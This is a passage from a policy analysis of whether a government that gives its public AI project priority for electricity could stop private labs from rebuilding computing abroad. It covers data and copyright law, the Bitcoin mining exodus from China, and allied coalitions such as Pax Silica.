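Canada and the Nordic countries are safer because their intelligence services work closely with American ones and have little reason to risk that relationship to steal a private company's weights. Spies from other countries could still target a site there, and the lab would need the same defenses against them as at home.

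### Data, privacy and copyright

Since April 2025, the US Justice Department has restricted deals that give six countries, including China, Russia and Iran, access to bulk sensitive data on Americans. Data counts as bulk at low thresholds, such as genomic data on more than 100 people or health data on more than 10,000. None of the likely host countries is on the list, so a lab could send such data to its own site in Finland. The rules matter more in Johor, because they also cover companies that are at least half owned from a listed country. A lab that gave a Chinese-owned landlord access to its users' health questions could break the rules.

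The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts sending personal data out of the European Economic Area, which includes Norway and Iceland. Companies can send it fairly freely to places whose protection the European Commission considers adequate. Canada qualifies for most commercial uses, but the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Malaysia don't. To train a model in any of those last three countries on its European users' conversations, a lab would need special contracts and would have to assess whether local surveillance laws undermined them.

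Building inside Europe avoids the transfer problem but can bring more of the lab's data under the GDPR, which covers processing by a company's European establishment even if the people concerned live outside Europe. A lab whose Finnish subsidiary runs its training site might therefore have to apply the GDPR to Americans' data as well. Fines can reach 4 percent of worldwide revenue.

Where a model was trained can decide a copyright case. The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London for training an image generator on its pictures, but dropped that claim during the 2025 trial because it lacked evidence that the training had happened in Britain. The judge ruled in November that the model's weights were not an infringing copy, since they didn't store the pictures.

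A week later, a Munich court reached a different conclusion, finding that OpenAI's models had memorized German song lyrics and that their weights contained unlawful copies. Higher courts may revise both judgments. If the German approach spreads, a lab could face copyright claims just for storing its weights in Europe.

A lab that trained its models outside the EU would still face European copyright rules if it sold them there. The EU's AI Act requires developers to have a policy for respecting copyright owners' opt-outs from AI training, and its preamble applies this requirement wherever the training took place. Singapore's copyright law is more permissive, and since 2021 has allowed companies to copy works for computational analysis, including for profit, if they have lawful access to them. But Singapore has hardly any power to offer a frontier lab, and its exception doesn't automatically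 cover copying across the border in Johor.

Residency laws, which keep certain data inside a country, mainly affect inference. The UAE, for example, generally requires health data from local patients to stay in the country. A lab that serves Emirati hospitals needs a local site to run its models, and it may not be able to bring the resulting data home for training. These laws give a lab a reason to build some capacity in each large market, but not to train there.

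### Data embassies

A lab that fears the host country's courts might ask for a data embassy, where another country's law applies. Estonia agreed with Luxembourg in 2017 to set one up for backups of its government records, and the Luxembourg authorities can't enter the site without Estonia's permission.

Gulf governments want to offer companies something similar. A 2018 law in Bahrain allows foreign customers' data in local data centers to remain subject to the law of the customers' own country. In April 2025, Saudi Arabia published a broader draft, the Global AI Hub Law, which would allow three types of site. A foreign government could run the first type for its own use, an operator could run the second under an agreement with a foreign government, and an ordinary provider could use the third to host customers' data under a foreign country's law.

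Such an arrangement would protect a lab's weights from a Saudi court as long as the Saudi government kept its word, but it would be a poor defense against energy favoritism. For an American lab, the foreign law governing the site would most likely be American, and the two stronger types of site would need an agreement with the same government that had given the lab low priority for power. Saudi Arabia would also still control the site's electricity.

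### Who operates data centers outside the United States

American law applies to many foreign data centers without any special agreement. Under international law, a government has authority over what happens in its territory. It can also regulate its own citizens and companies abroad, which lawyers call the nationality principle. The American CLOUD Act of 2018, for instance, requires US cloud providers to hand over data in response to a valid order, wherever they store it.

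Richardson and colleagues compiled their list of 775 foreign data center projects to measure how far this authority extends. They searched 193 countries by putting one standard question to an AI search tool, checked the results by hand, and found projects in 123 countries. For each project, they recorded who ran the site or provided cloud services there. Because few companies publish the number of chips they have, they used investment as a rough measure of computing capacity.

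| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| From the host country | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| From another country | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

The American share is much larger by investment than by number of projects because American sites tend to be bigger. The American share of investment could be from 48 to 84 percent, depending on who runs the unidentified sites. The wording of the search question may have lowered this share, because the question was about "sovereign compute projects" and an ordinary Amazon data center might not count as one. The $360 billion total includes sites that operators had only planned.

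Richardson and colleagues suggest that governments could have operators keep records of who uses their chips, check what AI companies say about their computing, and enforce rules. A US government that wanted to limit a lab's training in Norway could give the order to the lab's American cloud provider. This would work on chips already abroad, which export licenses control poorly.

A lab could avoid this by renting from a Norwegian operator, but the lab would still be an American company, and the U.S. government could give it the order directly. Building abroad only adds a second government with authority over the site.

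Legal authority over a foreign site doesn't guarantee control of it. The host country may forbid the operator to comply with American orders, or cut off the site's electricity. Richardson and colleagues note that the outcome depends on enforcement, cooperation and existing agreements between governments. An American company caught between the two governments would usually have more to lose in the United States, so it might obey Washington despite the host's objections.

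### Moving the company itself

The more drastic option is to move the company abroad along with its chips. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, has discussed this as poaching a frontier lab.

Other governments have a strong reason to try to poach a lab, because they probably couldn't build one themselves. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States and China have about 90 percent of the computing power for frontier AI, and that the cost of a leading model grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year. They conclude that almost no other country could keep up by training its own. The June directive also showed allies that they could lose access to American models overnight, and some European lawmakers called it a "kill switch".

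The staff would be the easiest part to move, though still difficult. Researchers can quit and take what they know. Former employees of Meta and Google DeepMind founded Mistral in Paris in 2023. Foreign researchers in the United States might be especially willing to leave, because an order like the one in June can cut off their access to their own work. Rozenshtein warns that lasting controls on weights would make it very hard for American labs to recruit them. But researchers who leave can't legally take the weights or code, and they start without a gigawatt of chips.

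A whole company has more to lose by leaving. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) put Anthropic's value at nearly $1 trillion in June. US tax law generally still treats a company as American if it moves under a foreign parent and its old shareholders own at least 80 percent of the new group. To get below 80 percent, a $1 trillion lab would have to merge with a foreign business worth more than $250 billion, because cash from new investors mostly doesn't count. Companies with at least a quarter of their staff, assets and income in the new country are exempt, but a lab would have to move much of its business there first.

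A lab based abroad might gain some customers and lose others. David Linthicum, a cloud analyst whom Roytburg interviewed, thought the June order could push foreign customers toward homegrown models. A lab based in Canada could appeal to them as a supplier that Washington couldn't shut off with one letter. But it would risk losing American government work, and companies with federal contracts might become wary of it too.

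The home government would also have several chances to stop the move. Transferring the weights to a foreign parent could require an export license. If a foreign fund bought control, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States could review the purchase, and the president could block it. The home government may still claim authority over the company after the move. The AI company Manus moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025, but when Meta agreed to buy it that December, Chinese officials began reviewing whether the deal complied with China's export rules.

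A lab that managed to leave the United States would still need American chips and would get them on worse terms. It would lose the exemption that lets companies with US headquarters take chips to Malaysia without a license, and it could lose its place on the UAE's list of approved companies. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the Diffusion Rule's exception for exporting closed weights was open only to companies headquartered in the United States and certain allied countries. If a future administration revived that exception, a lab that moved to Norway would probably still qualify, but one that moved to Abu Dhabi would not.

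## Whether energy favoritism at home needs the cooperation of allies

A government that favors its own AI project has to keep private labs from quickly replacing abroad most of the computing power they lose at home, even if some labs leave. Whether it can do that alone depends on how much the labs could rebuild, how soon, and who could prevent it.

### The leakage rate

When a government denies private labs capacity at home, the leakage rate is the share of that capacity they rebuild abroad. If it denies them 10 GW and they rebuild 60 percent, they lose 4 GW and get the other 6 GW late.

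The rate includes only capacity that labs build abroad because of the denial. Google's new campuses in Malaysia wouldn't count, since Google planned them anyway. The rate is hard to measure because nobody can observe what the labs would have built without the denial.

The delay can matter as much as the rate. Over five years, 10 GW of data centers would have supplied 50 gigawatt-years of computing. The table shows how much of that the labs lose if their foreign sites open on time, a year late or two years late.

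| Leakage rate | No delay | One year late | Two years late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 35 GW-years | 38 GW-years | 41 GW-years |
| 60% | 20 GW-years | 26 GW-years | 32 GW-years |
| 90% | 5 GW-years | 14 GW-years | 23 GW-years |

With 60 percent leakage and a two-year delay, the labs lose nearly two-thirds of the computing, even though they eventually rebuild most of the capacity. If the public project needs only a two-year lead, a two-year delay is enough at any leakage rate.

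Most of the financial loss comes from the sites that never open. If Phillips-Robins and colleagues' estimates for a 100-megawatt site scale in proportion to capacity, the missing 4 GW would have been worth about $400 billion to its owners. Delaying the other 6 GW by a year would cost about $33 billion.

### Bitcoin mining after China's ban

Bitcoin mining is the best-documented case of an energy-intensive computing industry moving abroad after a national ban. Miners run specialized computers that guess at the answer to a mathematical puzzle, and a correct guess earns new bitcoins. The hashrate is the number of guesses all the world's miners make per second, usually given in exahashes per second (EH/s). An exahash is a billion billion guesses.

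China cracked down on Bitcoin mining in May and June 2021. Its share of the world's hashrate had already fallen from 75.5 percent in September 2019 to 46 percent in April 2021, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. Other countries therefore had mining sites, and people who knew how to run them, before the crackdown.

The world's Bitcoin hashrate fell by 38 percent in June 2021 and regained 20 percent over July and August, according to Rauchs (2021), in *Geographic shift*. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) gives a low of 57 EH/s on June 27 and an almost complete recovery to 194 EH/s by December 21, about six months later. The hashrate set a record in February 2022. Single-day figures fluctuate, but the monthly data show the same pattern.

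Most of the growth was in the United States, where the hashrate rose from 26 EH/s in June 2021 to 71 EH/s in January 2022. Kazakhstan's share of the world total more than doubled, to 18 percent, between April and August 2021. Russia also gained at first but had lost ground by January, perhaps because its central bank wanted to outlaw mining.

The Cambridge figures allow a rough estimate of leakage. The August total implies that the ban removed about 62 EH/s. By January 2022, mining outside China had grown by about 47 EH/s from its low point, equal to 77 percent of the loss.

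That is closer to an upper limit than a best estimate, because foreign miners would have bought some new machines anyway. Many Chinese miners also never left. Reported mining in China fell to zero in July and August, then jumped to 30 EH/s in September. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance thinks it unlikely that anyone could have built that much hidden capacity in a month. More likely, miners had kept operating secretly all summer and hidden their location with foreign proxy servers.

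By January, China had about 40 EH/s, nearly two-thirds of what the ban had removed. If those were the old machines, only about a third of the original equipment could have moved abroad, and new machines would have made up the rest of the foreign growth. Manufacturers would probably have sold some of these new machines in China otherwise. The true leakage rate could easily be half the 77 percent.

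Secret mining has continued in China more than four years after the ban. The *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* from Hashrate Index, an industry data service, puts China's share of global hashrate at 14 percent in late 2025, the third largest of any country.

### How Kazakhstan put the miners last

Kazakhstan welcomed Bitcoin miners with tax breaks and some of the world's cheapest electricity. Its government capped power prices at 2 to 3 US cents per kilowatt-hour, according to Mellerud's *Bitcoin Mining Around the World*. Mining there grew from 500 megawatts in January 2021 to 1,500 in October.

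The grid couldn't cope, and rolling blackouts began that summer. In September, about three months after China's ban, the state grid operator, KEGOC, started cutting supplies to miners in the south. McGregor (2021), in *Kazakhstan welcomed the Bitcoin miners that China banned*, reports that a deputy energy minister blamed mining for an 8 percent jump in electricity demand, which normally grows by 1 or 2 percent a year. Officials thought unregistered miners might be using twice as much power as registered ones. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev complained that the country saw almost no financial return from its mining industry, the world's second largest. Some miners were already moving again, to Russia and the United States.

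In January 2022, KEGOC cut the miners off entirely for a week. Their planned supply was "completely canceled," according to a memo quoted in *Kazakh Crypto Miners Cut Off From Electricity Supply Until End of January* (Gkritsi, 2022). A huge blackout hit Central Asia a day after the cutoff began (Bloomberg, *Kazakhstan Unplugged Bitcoin Miners Before Blackout Hit Region*, 2022). KEGOC's *Regarding the causes of power outages in the southern regions of Kazakhstan* (2022) traces the blackout to a short circuit at a power plant in Uzbekistan, though miners are easy to blame for it.

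A law signed in February 2023 made the miners' low priority permanent. They may use grid power only when there is a surplus, and they have to bid for it. CoinDesk's *Kazakhstan's President Signs Legislation to Limit Energy Usage of Crypto Mining* (2023) lists exemptions for imported electricity, renewable energy and off-grid generators. By May 2023, the industry had shrunk to 400 megawatts, a little over a quarter of its peak.

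The miners had left a country that refused them power for Kazakhstan, where they ended up last in line for electricity. A government that practices energy favoritism at home might therefore need less help from host countries than the early figures suggest, because a host short of electricity has its own reasons to cut off newcomers. But Kazakhstan had an old grid and artificially low prices. American miners faced nothing similar, and the United States kept its lead in mining.

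### Why frontier training would move less easily

A bitcoin miner could buy machines without an export license, put them in a shipping container and plug them in wherever there was spare power. Each machine works independently, so a site can have ten or ten thousand. At its peak, Kazakhstan's mining industry used about as much power as one or two frontier training sites, but it was spread over a vast country.

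Miners also had little to hide from their hosts, because a stolen mining machine is worth only its purchase price. A lab, by contrast, could lose its lead if its model weights were stolen. The miners who stayed in China escaped notice by using off-grid power at small, scattered sites. A lab couldn't hide frontier training that way, at home or abroad, because a gigawatt campus shows up in satellite images during construction.

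Higher revenue is the one thing that would make AI more mobile than mining. In Mellerud's example, a miner earns $0.25 per kilowatt-hour in a good market. At that rate, a 100-megawatt site would earn about $220 million a year. The same site full of AI chips would earn about $2.4 billion in the Carnegie model. A lab could therefore offer a host far more for its electricity than any miner could, and could also afford to build its own power plant.

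Data centers also moved more slowly than miners after Singapore's pause, with Johor taking more than five years to reach 400 megawatts.

A better guide for frontier labs is the amount of foreign power that could plausibly become available within about three years.

| Source of power | Size | Why a displaced lab might not get it |
|---|---|---|
| Alberta's new grid connections through 2028 | 1.2 GW | Developers have asked for more than 16 GW |
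| Stargate UAE | 1 GW | War risk, chip approvals and OpenAI's prior claim |
| Malaysia's unused contracts | 0.97 GW | Divided among many data centers |
| Stargate Norway, both phases | 0.52 GW | Microsoft has a large contract there |
| Québec's unused authorizations | 0.47 GW | Divided among 20 accounts |
| British Columbia's AI allocation | 0.3 GW | The next contest is in 2028 |

The total is about 4.5 GW. It leaves out planned campuses without a firm date or power supply, such as Wonder Valley in Alberta and most of Saudi Arabia's projects, so it isn't a strict limit. But other customers want nearly all of the 4.5 GW. If 10 GW were denied at home, displaced labs might get 1 to 3 GW of it, a leakage rate of 10 to 30 percent. Reaching the 60 percent leakage in the earlier example would probably take until the 2030s.

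The share of denied capacity that labs replace abroad also depends on how much a government denies. Labs might replace all of a 2 GW denial, but they would struggle to replace a tenth of a 50 GW one.

### Four cases

How much a government needs its allies depends mainly on whether it controls the supply of chips. In the table, a host counts as cooperating if it refuses electricity to labs that the policy has displaced.

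| | Hosts cooperate | Hosts do not cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| **The favoring state controls chip exports** | Leakage is close to zero | Leakage is low, mostly through chips already abroad and rented computing |
| **It does not control them** | Leakage is low while every major host keeps its promise | Leakage is high and limited only by the hosts' power |

The United States is the only country in the top row. It can refuse export licenses, and the June 2026 directive to Anthropic showed that it can also control a single company by letter. It could block most routes abroad on its own. The main gaps would be chips that had left before the policy began and foreign cloud companies that own chips and would rent them to a lab.

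Acting alone would still cause friction with allies. The Netherlands joined Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that cooperate on AI supply chains, in June 2026. On the same trip to Washington, its trade minister lobbied against the proposed MATCH Act, which would let the United States restrict what the Dutch company ASML sells to China. IO+'s *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row* (2026) reports that the Dutch government regards the bill as an infringement on its strategic autonomy. The bill is at least aimed at China, a common rival. Norway would have less reason to accept a ban on chips for an American lab on its soil, because the ban would serve American industrial policy.

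Washington could reduce the offense by refusing licenses only to displaced labs and letting Norwegian buyers have all the chips they wanted. Then it would have to check that those buyers weren't renting the chips to the labs.

The commercial cost of the ban depends on how scarce chips are. Computing equipment for 6 GW would cost roughly $170 billion to $190 billion at the Carnegie model's prices. While demand for chips exceeds supply, Nvidia could sell most of that equipment to other buyers. If demand slumped, it would lose the sales and lobby hard against the ban.

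Britain is in the bottom row. Giving a public project first claim on British electricity would hardly slow Google DeepMind, which is based in London but can use its parent company's data centers in other countries. Britain can't stop Nvidia from supplying those sites, and its slow grid already gives companies a reason to build elsewhere.

A single EU country has even less control, because EU law generally protects a company's freedom to set up in another member state. The EU as a whole could refuse to let a lab sell models in Europe if the lab had trained them abroad to avoid European restrictions. That would hurt a company with many European customers, but it would also deprive those customers of a leading model. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the EU's share of the world's high-performance AI computing at less than 5 percent, so Europeans would have few substitutes of their own.

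### Why an ally would take the displaced lab

Suppose ten allies agree to refuse displaced labs, and one of them considers breaking the agreement. Hosting a lab would bring that country $1 billion a year. It would also shrink the public project's lead, which would cost the group $5 billion a year, or $500 million for each member. The host would have a net gain of $500 million a year, while the other nine would lose $4.5 billion between them.

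These figures are invented, but host countries do gain from data centers. Sweden's electricity tax alone would raise about $350 million a year from a one-gigawatt site. Hosting also brings influence. Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest that a country or bloc with even a single-digit percentage of the world's AI computing could have leverage similar to an oil exporter's, if others believed it would switch that computing off.

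Suspicion between governments makes the problem worse. If Finland expects the UAE to accept the lab, refusing it protects nothing and loses Finland the tax revenue. Each government can reasonably tell its voters that the lab would have built somewhere anyway.

Some allies are more tempted than others to host these projects. Québec already turns away projects it could host and would probably welcome a diplomatic reason to refuse more. Abu Dhabi, however, is building a 5 GW campus and needs tenants. An agreement among allies would therefore be easiest to reach with the governments whose decisions it would change least.

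Defection would be easy to see because a government can't hide a gigawatt campus, though it may not know who is renting the chips inside. Punishing a host would be harder unless some member of the group controls something the host needs.

### The global minimum tax

Governments faced the same problem with corporate taxes. Each could attract companies by taxing them less than its neighbors did, but together they lost revenue. In 2021, more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax in talks led by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Under the agreement, multinationals with annual revenue of €750 million or more should pay at least 15 percent tax on their profits in every country where they operate.

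The agreement can work even if some countries don't keep to the 15 percent minimum. If a company earns $1 billion in a country that taxes it at 5 percent, it pays $50 million there, and another country where the group operates can collect the remaining $100 million. The low-tax country gains little by undercutting, because the company pays the same total, so it has a reason to collect the money itself. Several likely hosts for data centers have decided to do so, including the UAE and Malaysia, which both introduced a 15 percent top-up tax in 2025.

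The United States then obtained an exemption, after Congress considered a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that applied the rules to American companies. In June 2025, the G7 agreed to exempt American companies from the parts of the system that let one country tax profits earned in another, and the wider group of about 147 countries accepted this in January 2026. American companies still owe the top-up taxes that host countries charge on local profits. The minimum tax is in force in dozens of countries, but its main penalty for undercutting the minimum rate no longer applies to the companies that own most frontier AI.

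Energy favoritism would need a penalty like the top-up tax to make hosting unprofitable. Refusing to license chips comes closest, and it also works without the host's consent. But only the United States can use it effectively, while dozens of governments can collect a tax.

Electricity is also a harder case than tax. The minimum tax rules exempt some profit in proportion to a company's local buildings, equipment and payroll, because governments mainly wanted to stop companies from moving profits on paper. A gigawatt data center is the kind of real investment that the exemption protects. Enforcement also has to come sooner. A tax office can collect unpaid tax two years later, but cutting off a site abroad after a lab has finished training a model there doesn't undo the training.

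### Coalitions designed to build more

The best-developed plan for allied cooperation on data centers would make leakage worse. Phillips-Robins and colleagues want the United States and other democracies to spread private construction of AI data centers among themselves because, they argue, no single democracy has enough power, land and political support. Canada has hydropower, northern Europe has cool weather and renewable energy, and Australia has sunshine. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, twice the size of Saudi Arabia's, could help pay. Voters might also accept data centers more readily if no one country had to host most of them.

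The plan includes faster approval for investments between allies and export rules that favor coalition members. Both would make it easier for a displaced lab to build abroad. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also object to a tool the US government might use for energy favoritism. The Defense Production Act lets the government order suppliers to put some customers ahead of others for scarce equipment, and they warn that such orders could misfire in a fast-moving industry. They would rather increase the supply of equipment than direct who gets it.

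The argument is strong if the main danger is that China or another authoritarian state will overtake the democracies. In that case, a data center in Finland is a gain for the United States, whoever owns it. Someone who worries more about private companies controlling the most powerful AI would count the same data center as a loss. Estimating the leakage rate can't settle this disagreement, because it is about which danger matters more.

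If allies adopted common security standards and a common list of approved data centers for another purpose, they could also agree to keep a displaced lab off the list. Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest negotiating export preferences with allies instead of imposing them as the Diffusion Rule did. Negotiation might make such an agreement last longer.

Pax Silica is the closest existing equivalent to this coalition. The Trump administration launched it in December 2025, and it had 25 signatories by August 2026, according to *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the US technology think tank ITIF. Its members include the UAE, Qatar and Sweden (Atlantic Council, *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed*). Canada was not a member as of mid-2026.

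In the *Pax Silica Declaration*, the members promise to "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology. They also praise private industry's "immense creative and financial power" and hope to build data centers together. The declaration doesn't oblige a member to refuse a lab that another member has given low priority for power. The most useful passage for a government that favors some labs over others is a line on cooperating to enforce each country's policies for protecting sensitive technology. American officials could cite it, but it was written with hostile outsiders in mind, and a member could easily reply that an American lab isn't one.

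The Atlantic Council explains that Pax Silica is less concerned with restricting access to frontier AI than the Biden administration was. India, Singapore and the UAE resented their second-tier status under that administration's Diffusion Rule. Pax Silica instead offers its members help buying American AI products. Asking them to turn away an American customer would reverse that offer.

The group has also produced few concrete results. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* defends it as the best available forum but reports that critics call it non-binding and unfocused. Pax Pass, the group's system for tracking high-value AI goods, starts in Panama and could eventually help with enforcement by showing officials where chips are going.

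On November 15, 2026, ten members went a little further in the San Francisco Declaration, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). They called the protection of sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure "a shared endeavor" and resolved to set up working groups, including one on AI security. The UAE, Qatar, Britain and Singapore signed, but none of the Nordic countries did. The working groups would be a natural place to negotiate a rule on displaced labs, but as of early December the members don't appear to have proposed one.

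### Joint projects and their private rivals

Some proposals for an international AI project deal with private competitors directly. The strictest is the Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, which Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed in 2023. MAGIC would develop the most advanced AI, and its members would ban everyone else from doing so. Under the ban, a lab with plenty of electricity in Norway still couldn't legally train a frontier model there. Members would have almost no need for energy favoritism, but persuading governments to accept the ban would be far harder than persuading them to ration power.

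The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024) is less restrictive and would let private labs keep operating under regulation. Member countries would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely, and work together to stop outsiders from undercutting them, partly through export controls on chips. The proposal pairs these controls with a reward. A country that turned down a data center would get access to AI systems in return, so it would gain less by defecting.

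William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research institute that studies the transition to advanced AI, have looked to Intelsat as a model for a joint AI project. Governments founded Intelsat, a satellite organization, in 1964, with the United States as the dominant shareholder. Under its 1971 agreement, a member that wanted to use a separate international satellite system had to consult the others and avoid doing Intelsat significant economic harm. A joint AI project could adopt a similar clause for data centers, requiring members to consult their partners before giving a gigawatt of power to a private rival.

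Intelsat's clause held for about a decade. Then the United States, the largest member and the one with the most influence over the rule, ended it. In 1984, President Reagan decided that competing systems were in the American national interest, and private rivals followed.

Forethought has also questioned whether the West should have a single AI project, because it could concentrate too much power. Preventing labs from building abroad would increase that risk, because their ability to leave is a check on a badly run public project, even if it is inconvenient for a well-run one.

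### Whether slow construction makes coordination unnecessary

A government that gives a public AI project priority for power and land might decide not to seek its allies' cooperation. Even the UAE needs almost two years to get a new site running, and Canada and the Nordic countries have little power to spare. The government might therefore expect private labs to move abroad so slowly that the public project could get far ahead before any ally had to choose between that government and the labs.

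That argument is convincing for the first two years, and the estimate of 10 to 30 percent leakage supports it. But for frontier training, the size of the largest foreign site matters more than total leakage. If 10 GW were denied and only 1 GW leaked, the rate would be just 10 percent. Yet if one lab had that whole gigawatt at a single site in Abu Dhabi, it could still do a training run at today's frontier.

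One gigawatt may not be enough for long. If training runs grow to the 8 GW that Pilz and colleagues projected for 2030, no foreign site is likely to be big enough. However, more efficient training methods would let labs do more with the same power.

Small foreign sites could also help a lab train at home. Energy favoritism as described here denies labs new power but lets them keep their existing data centers. Anthropic's accounts suggest that up to about a third of its computing spending goes to serving paying and free users. If a lab with 3 GW in the United States served all its users from scattered sites in Johor, Québec and elsewhere, it would free about 1 GW at home for training. The real gain would be smaller because the freed chips would be spread over several campuses and some customers would insist on domestic service. Still, a government that watched only for large foreign training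 sites would not notice this shift.

Coordination with allies is therefore very important for a long policy but not for a short one. A government that expects to favor its project for five years should start negotiating with them at the beginning, because a host will find it much harder to refuse a site it has already connected.

### When the Gulf stays outside

A joint project would change its members' incentives. If Canada, Norway, Sweden and Finland owned shares and had a right to use the project's models, helping a private rival would damage their own investment. They could also treat the project's sites as their national contribution to AI and give those sites the electricity the labs wanted.

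If Canada and Norway refused, Alberta, British Columbia, Québec and Narvik would no longer be possible power sources, and the total would fall from about 4.5 GW to 2 GW. About 1 GW of that would be in the UAE and slightly less in Malaysia. The Malaysian power is split among separate sites, while the Emirati gigawatt could be on one campus, so the site best suited to frontier training would still be available.

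If the United States belonged to the project, it could use export controls to keep disfavored labs from building in the UAE. Washington already decides which labs get chips there, so the project wouldn't need the Emirati government to refuse anything. American labs can take chips to Canada and the Nordic countries without a license, so the project would need its partners there to refuse electricity to disfavored labs. Combining export controls with electricity refusals would strain diplomatic relations less than a worldwide chip ban, because Washington would not have to restrict exports to its closest allies.

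It would still mean a dispute with the UAE, which has paid heavily for its access to chips and fought alongside the United States against Iran. As the last large place where a displaced lab could build, the UAE could charge the lab more or ask the project for something valuable in return for turning it away, most obviously membership. Emirati membership would give the project capital and quick access to power, but it would also expose some of the project's most sensitive work to Iranian drones and to a government that other members might not trust with the model weights.

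Pax Silica would overlap only partly with such a project, since it includes Sweden, the UAE and Qatar but not Canada. A project that grew out of it would start with the cooperation of the UAE and Qatar and would have to persuade Canada's federal and provincial governments to join.

If a joint project didn't include the United States, displaced labs would have a much larger alternative than the Gulf. If Britain, Canada and the Nordic countries gave the project first claim on their electricity, any lab they displaced could move to Texas, where it could buy Nvidia's chips without an export license.
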